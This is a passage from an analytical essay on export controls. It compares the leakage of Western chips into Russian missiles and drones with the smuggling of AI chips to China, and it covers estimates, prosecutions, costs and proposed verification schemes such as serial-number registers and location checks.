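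Dividing the change in spending by the change in price gives the change in quantity. Suppose Russia used to buy 100 chips at $1 each. If its spending halves and the price doubles, it gets 25 chips, so the quantity falls by 75% while the value falls by 50%. If the price doubles but its spending stays the same, it gets 50 chips.

Russia spent about 2.6 times as much per month on Analog Devices products in 2023 as in 2021, but it paid 2.2 times the price, so it got roughly a fifth more parts. It also spent more on Texas Instruments products than before the invasion, but got fewer parts.

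Russia was importing about $11 billion worth of priority goods a year in 2023. If the Bank of Finland's 75% markup applies to them, a rough estimate is that nearly $5 billion of that was markup. Civilian buyers paid much of it, since many of these goods go into ordinary computers and telecoms equipment.

In *Working Around Sanctions*, Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) found that Russia's import prices rose 15.7% between the first and second quarters of 2022, even though Russia was turning to cheaper supplier countries. They also found that countries outside the coalition had fully replaced the lost trade in two thirds of strategic products.

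### Pressure on banks

Traders in Hong Kong can ignore American export law more easily than their banks can ignore US Treasury sanctions. In December 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which authorised secondary sanctions (penalties on foreigners who do business with a sanctioned party) against foreign banks that handle payments for Russia's arms industry. Payment problems were soon holding back Russian imports, according to *Are Western Trade Sanctions Effective*, a paper from the Vienna economics institute wiiw.

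In an average month of 2023, Russia bought between $1 million and $10 million worth of tier 3.A goods from India. These goods include voltage converters and navigation equipment. Risinger and Hilgenstock found that these purchases rose to $69 million in June 2024 and $137 million in August, when only China was selling Russia more, then fell to $7 million in September.

The US deputy Treasury secretary, Wally Adeyemo, had reportedly written to the Indian Banks' Association in July to warn its members about such payments. Imports peaked a month after the letter, perhaps because banks took time to react or traders were completing existing orders. Risinger and Hilgenstock attribute the collapse mainly to the threat of sanctions, and to a lesser extent to efforts by Russia and India to balance their trade. A 95% fall in one month is hard to explain without a sudden intervention, and the banks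 are the most obvious source of one.

The Indian figures don't show whether Russian buyers then went without or found the same parts in another country. Risinger and Hilgenstock found no immediate jump in the price premium Russia paid China after the December 2023 executive order.

### Weapons output

A senior Western sanctions official told the Financial Times that Chinese companies overcharging the Russians was a pretty good outcome, Ukrinform reports. But Russia paid the higher prices and built more weapons anyway. Bilousova and colleagues cite Ukrainian government estimates that Russia could make about 50 missiles a month in 2022, about 100 in mid-2023 and about 115 by the end of that year.

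Drone production grew even faster. CAR and Hayes cite an estimate that Russia built at least 4,700 Shahed-type drones between January and August 2024, or nearly 600 a month. Russia planned about 11,000 strike drones for August 2026, nearly 20 times that monthly rate. The plan may cover more types of drone, but that could not account for such a large increase.

The controls did not stop Russia from expanding production, but they may still have slowed it. Nobody knows how many missiles Russia would have built with free access to Western parts. Output would have risen in any case, because Russia was moving to wartime production and building new factories. Russia also had chips in stock from before the invasion, so the growth in 2023 is a weak test of controls that began in 2022.

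Raising Russia's costs does not necessarily limit its weapons output, because most of the parts are cheap compared with the weapon. If the price of a chip needed for a missile rises from $5 to $20, the plant will pay the extra $15. A manufacturer of lifts or washing machines may not, so a shortage would tend to hit civilian industry before missile production. Higher prices would limit weapons output only if they used up money that the arms industry could not replace, and none of these studies shows that.

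Delays and redesigns could matter more than price. A plant loses engineering time when it waits months for a chip or has to fit a Russian one instead, as the makers of the Kh-69 seem to have done, and this loss doesn't appear in trade data. Bilousova and colleagues mention Ukrainian intelligence reports of a slowdown in Russia's arms industry in late 2023, but the reports gave no details about individual weapons. To measure the loss, researchers would need Russian production targets from before the controls, or records of assembly lines that stopped for lack of parts.

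Russia has also become dependent on China. *China's Support for Russia* (Deryugina and Shepotylo, 2026) estimates that close to 60% of all Russian imports now come from there, and gives Chinese support as a key reason Russia's arms industry has held up better than most analysts expected in 2022. In November 2026 China imposed new export controls on components that Russia uses to build and operate Shahed drones (The Moscow Times, *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia*, 2026). If China enforces them, Russia will find it harder to replace its supplier than it did in 2022.

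## What does the Russian case imply for controls on AI chips?

China is the main route for Western chips into Russia and also the target of US controls on AI chips. BIS issued the controls on Russia and those on AI chips in 2022, and has to enforce both.

### The controls on AI chips

Before October 2022, US rules on sales to China, like the early rules on Russia, mostly depended on whether the seller knew of a military use. According to CSIS, BIS concluded that this test no longer worked because China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made military uses hard to spot. On 7 October 2022, BIS restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to all of China.

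Nvidia, the American company with an estimated 80 to 95% of the AI chip market, then sold China the A800 and H800, which stayed just within the limits. Chinese companies could buy them legally until BIS tightened the rules in October 2023. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, puts the two chips' performance only 10 to 30% below that of the banned versions.

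The US has since both tightened and loosened its rules. In April 2025 it restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had been selling to China. That December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. A year later, Washington still allowed H200 sales case by case but not sales of Blackwell, the next generation, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Nvidia has stopped selling the licensed H200s. Like a Texas Instruments chip in a missile, an Nvidia chip in a Chinese data centre proves little about leakage on its own, because it could be an H800 bought legally in the summer of 2023 or an H200 sold under a licence.

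The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary. BIS also began requiring licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, but exempted many American-owned buyers.

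Congress may add to this with the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for AI chips sold abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026). On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with a measure that would bar Blackwell sales to China for at least 18 months. As of 4 December, neither was law.

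### Who cites the Russian case

In December 2022, CSIS cited the RUSI and CAR findings in calling for an extra $44.6 million a year for BIS. About $25 million would pay for better data systems, because BIS analysts were doing most of their work with Google searches and Microsoft Excel. Most of the rest would pay for 48 more enforcement staff.

The wreckage was weak evidence about the new controls, though BIS may well have needed the money. Nearly all the parts that could be dated in 2022 were from before the invasion, so they showed how Russia had got around the narrow rules of 2014. It was too early to judge the 2022 controls on Russia, which, like the AI chip controls, apply to a whole country. CSIS also noted that earlier US measures against the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE had been easier to enforce than most, because so few companies make advanced chips.

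CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), also by Grunewald and Fist, cites Russia as a precedent, noting that sellers in mainland China and Hong Kong sold it about $570 million worth of US chips in 2022. The 2025 paper by Grunewald and Fist puts the 2021 figure at $51 million. The increase is good evidence that Chinese traders will ignore American export law when it is profitable. It is weaker evidence of how many AI chips they can get, because a Hong Kong trader can often buy an ordinary voltage converter lawfully and breaks US law only by sending it on to Russia, whereas a banned AI chip should never have reached Hong Kong.

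In December 2024 the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations judged the controls on both Russia and China ineffective. They urged BIS to charge companies with knowing violations if they fail to look into clear warning signs.

CSIS, CNAS and the Senate staff all want stronger enforcement. The president of Kalashnikov, the Russian arms maker, makes the bluntest claim that controls are futile. CSIS quotes him as calling it "a fantasy" to think anyone could cut Russia off from the world's electronic components. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but his claim has some merit for cheap parts that go into every kind of machine.

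People who call the AI chip controls futile seldom mention Russia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025, arguing mainly that they had pushed Chinese customers towards Chinese chip makers. His argument would hold even if no chips had evaded the controls. Others point to the Chinese lab DeepSeek, which built its V3 and R1 models despite the controls. Grunewald and Fist reply that DeepSeek trained those models on H800 chips, which it had been allowed to buy.

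### How many AI chips leak

Investigators can take apart Russian missiles that land in Ukraine, but they can't do the same with a Chinese data centre, and Chinese law limits what BIS can investigate in China. Grunewald and Fist therefore used news reports and online listings to estimate how many AI chips smugglers brought into China in 2024. Their estimate ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000.

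The estimate comes mainly from multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters had found around 70 sellers openly advertising banned Nvidia chips in China and had verified 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist allowed for 38 to 150 sellers, each selling between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. The geometric means of those ranges are about 75 sellers and 130 chips a month each, which gives about 118,000 chips a year. They also gave a one-in-five chance that a second channel was operating, in which cloud companies elsewhere in Asia order chips in bulk and pass some on. They ran simulations across all these ranges.

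The weak point in the median estimate of 140,000 chips is the assumed number of chips per seller. Sellers in the news reports averaged about 200 chips a year, the bottom of the assumed range. Seventy sellers at that rate would sell 14,000 chips, a tenth of the median. But the reports also describe single orders of 2,000 chips or more, and the largest smugglers have the most reason to stay out of the news. An estimate of tens of thousands would fit the evidence about as well as 140,000 does.

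If the median estimate is right, smuggled chips made up about 10% of the computing power China acquired in 2024 for training AI models, but the range is 1 to 40%. Nvidia's legally sold H20s and Huawei's Ascend chips supplied much of the rest. Grunewald and Fist cite reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, had made two to three million pieces of silicon for Huawei's chips, enough for roughly 750,000 to 1.1 million finished Ascends. In 2025 US authorities were investigating TSMC's role in those orders. If the orders broke the controls, that breach was several times larger than the smuggling.

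SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, gives a later and higher estimate of more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reaching China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly 750,000 to a million chips. This is a running total, so it doesn't contradict an estimate of 140,000 for 2024 alone.

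Prosecutions give firmer evidence, though only of individual cases. In 2026 the US indicted three men affiliated with Super Micro, an American server maker, on charges of conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that the alleged scheme used dummy servers to deceive inspectors. The Justice Department is also investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled any.

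Until the first indictments, in 2025, Nvidia argued that its chips were not being smuggled into China. On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, its chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed computers containing them were (quoted in Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The dispute is now about how much smuggling there is.

### Nvidia hardware in Russia

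Nvidia products have reached Russia. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported that the V2U, a Russian attack drone that can find targets by itself, contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin module. The Jetson is a small computer for robots and cameras, and the cheaper versions cost a few hundred dollars. It runs AI software but is impractical for building a training cluster, so for export controls it is more like the microcontrollers in other drones than the chips used to train AI.

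The Indian case is closer to the Chinese one. Nearly 9,000 AI chips worth $300 million, or about $33,000 each, reached Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Grunewald and Fist cite. So a middleman in a third country can divert bulky, expensive AI hardware as well as voltage converters. The chips were also enough for a serious cluster by the standards of 2023, when CNAS thought a leading model took thousands or tens of thousands.

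### How far the comparison holds

Smugglers who supply Russia with Western microchips and those who supply China with AI chips both buy through shell companies in third countries and hide the real customer. Some Nvidia servers have passed through Hong Kong on their way to mainland China.

BIS enforces both the controls on Russia and those on AI chips, and it has few staff. In 2025 it had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. Its enforcement budget was $55 million in 2024, and Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers made more than twice that in profit from three reported cases. That estimate is hard to reconcile with their own finding that smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones, since a small markup leaves little profit. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the whole agency in fiscal 2027, up from $191 million in 2025,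 but Avellar and Grunewald think even that would not be enough.

Missing AI chips should be easier to notice than the chips Russia uses in weapons, because the total supply is much smaller. Russia needs more chips than a Chinese AI lab does. By the end of 2023 it could build 115 missiles a month, which at about 800 components each, as in the Kh-69, would take 1.1 million parts a year, some of them Russian. But the world's factories ship hundreds of billions of chips a year, and nobody would notice a million missing. CNAS put the total stock of exported AI chips under US control at only about a million in 2023, so 10,000 missing chips would have been 1% of the total.

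Smuggling a small number of chips also helps an AI lab less than it helps a missile maker. A hundred smuggled guidance processors can complete a hundred missiles, but a hundred smuggled H100s are too few to train a leading model. CNAS argued that holding smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year would significantly hinder China. Controls on AI chips can therefore achieve much of their purpose even if some chips get through, while controls on missile parts have to stop nearly all of them.

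AI chips also have fewer sellers to watch. Nvidia dominates the market, and its chips reach customers through a few server makers and large distributors, although the resellers below them are many and scattered. Nvidia can refuse to supply a server maker that is careless about who it sells to. CAR also traced missile parts to a handful of large distributors, but those companies handle a vast number of cheap parts from many manufacturers.

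Two other differences favour China. It makes its own AI chips, which are a better fallback than Russia has for many of its processors, although Grunewald and Fist rated the best banned American chip two to three times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2025. Chinese AI labs can also rent chips in other countries without bringing them into China, whereas a missile has to carry its chips. Until November 2026 much of this renting was legal. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the new rule, which suggests that rented chips, which counts of smuggled chips leave out, were a large part of China's supply.

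### What a higher price does

Suppose Russia pays four times the normal price for every part in its missiles, and a Chinese company pays 50% extra for a cluster of 100,000 AI chips. The table assumes normal prices of $5 for a missile part and $40,000 for an AI chip. The chip price is CNAS's figure from 2023. A reported 2024 order for 2,400 smuggled H100s was priced at $50,000 per chip.

| | A year of missiles | One AI cluster |
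|---|---|---|
| Number of parts | 1.1 million | 100,000 |
| Cost at normal prices | $5.5 million | $4 billion |
| Extra cost | $17 million | $2 billion |

The markup on AI chips is a much smaller percentage but costs over a hundred times as much. If the average missile part cost $50 instead of $5, Russia would pay only about $170 million extra. An arms plant could pay that and build the same number of missiles. With the markup on AI chips, a company with a fixed budget of $4 billion would get about 67,000 chips instead of 100,000, or a third less computing power.

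Chinese buyers don't seem to have paid such a markup in 2024, when smuggled chips cost about as much as legal ones in the US and arrived within weeks. The controls may hold back the best-funded labs by limiting how many chips are for sale at any price, rather than by making them more expensive. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money.

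### Checking where the chips are

AI chips have serial numbers, so BIS could keep a register of who owns each one and where it should be. It could then pick chips at random and ask the owners to produce them. CNAS gives a formula for the number of checks needed:

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

S is the number of chips in the register, N is the number of missing chips BIS wants to be able to detect, and p is the confidence it wants. With a million chips and 10,000 missing, each check has a 1% chance of hitting a missing chip. The chance that n checks find no missing chips is therefore 0.99ⁿ, which falls to 10% after about 229 checks. If BIS makes 229 checks and finds every chip it checks in place, it can be about 90% confident that fewer than 10,000 are missing.

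BIS would need to make about 460 checks a year to have that confidence for every six-month period. It made around 1,000 checks on exports of all kinds in 2021. CNAS estimated that a full programme would cost about $11 million a year, including spare capacity for 30,000 inspections.

The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips that are missing. With ten million chips in the register, detecting the same 10,000 missing chips would take about 2,300 checks per period. The formula holds only if the register is complete, BIS picks chips at random, and a missing chip always fails the check. The Super Micro indictment makes the last condition doubtful. If fakes passed half the time, BIS would need about 460 checks instead of 229. A failed check wouldn't prove smuggling, because owners also lose and scrap chips, so BIS would have to investigate each failure.

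None of this would work for the chips in Russian missiles. A date code identifies a batch at best, many cheap parts have no serial number, and nobody records who owns a voltage converter inside a washing machine. Even with a perfect register, detecting the diversion of a million parts out of a hundred billion would take about 230,000 checks.

A trusted server can also check whether an AI chip is nearby by sending it a message and timing the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is close. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The method can't locate chips in transit, and a determined smuggler may be able to fool it.

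The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track its chips for US government audits.
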